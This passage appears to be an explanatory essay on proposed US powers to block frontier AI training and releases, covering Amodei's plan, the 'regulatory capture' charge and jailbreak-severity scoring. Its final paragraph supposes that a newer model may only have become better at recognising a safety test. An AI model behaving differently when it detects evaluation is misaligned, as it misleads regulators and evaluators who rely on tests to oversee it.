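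The SAFE AI Act could apply earlier, to models still inside the company, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. That is a long time for frontier models. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview and was selling a comparable model nine weeks later.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed similar powers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). His plan includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Because the plan covers training, it would also apply to models that a company never sells, which most release rules would not cover.

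David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Regulatory capture means that companies shape or control the rules meant to restrain them. Large companies can afford evaluators, auditors and lawyers more easily than new competitors, so rules that cost every company the same may help the leaders stay ahead. Anthropic would also have more influence over a regulator if it had proposed most of the regulator's methods.

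The charge is plausible, but the plan would also burden Anthropic, because a power to block training would first affect the few companies that train the strongest models. In its June statement objecting to the Commerce order, Anthropic also wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. On 30 November it delayed its own newest model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company wanted time to strengthen its protections and urged the federal government to adopt pauses in training. Amodei said the delay could be longer if progress was unsatisfactory by January. A company can want both safer competitors and fewer of them, so the better test of the charge is whether a smaller developer could meet the proposed rules at a reasonable cost.

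Anthropic objected to the June order on the grounds that one narrow jailbreak should not be enough to recall a model, and warned that such a standard would halt new releases across the industry. The same objection applies to these proposals, so a law would have to specify how serious a finding must be. Anthropic has proposed scoring each jailbreak by how much ability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can use it and how easily others can find it. The proposal is sensible, though Anthropic has a stake in it because its own products would be scored.

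Other countries have their own reason to worry about an American power to block models. The June order stopped European customers from using a model that Americans had judged dangerous, and those customers had no say in the decision. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers afterward described Washington's ability to cut off access as a "kill switch".

A misleading test would also do more harm if governments could block releases. If a regulator had used the institute's simulations to decide on releases, it would have stopped Mythos 5 and cleared Mythos 5.1 without knowing whether the newer model behaved better or had only become better at recognising a test. To find out, the regulator might need the right to demand details that the institute did not have about how the models were trained.
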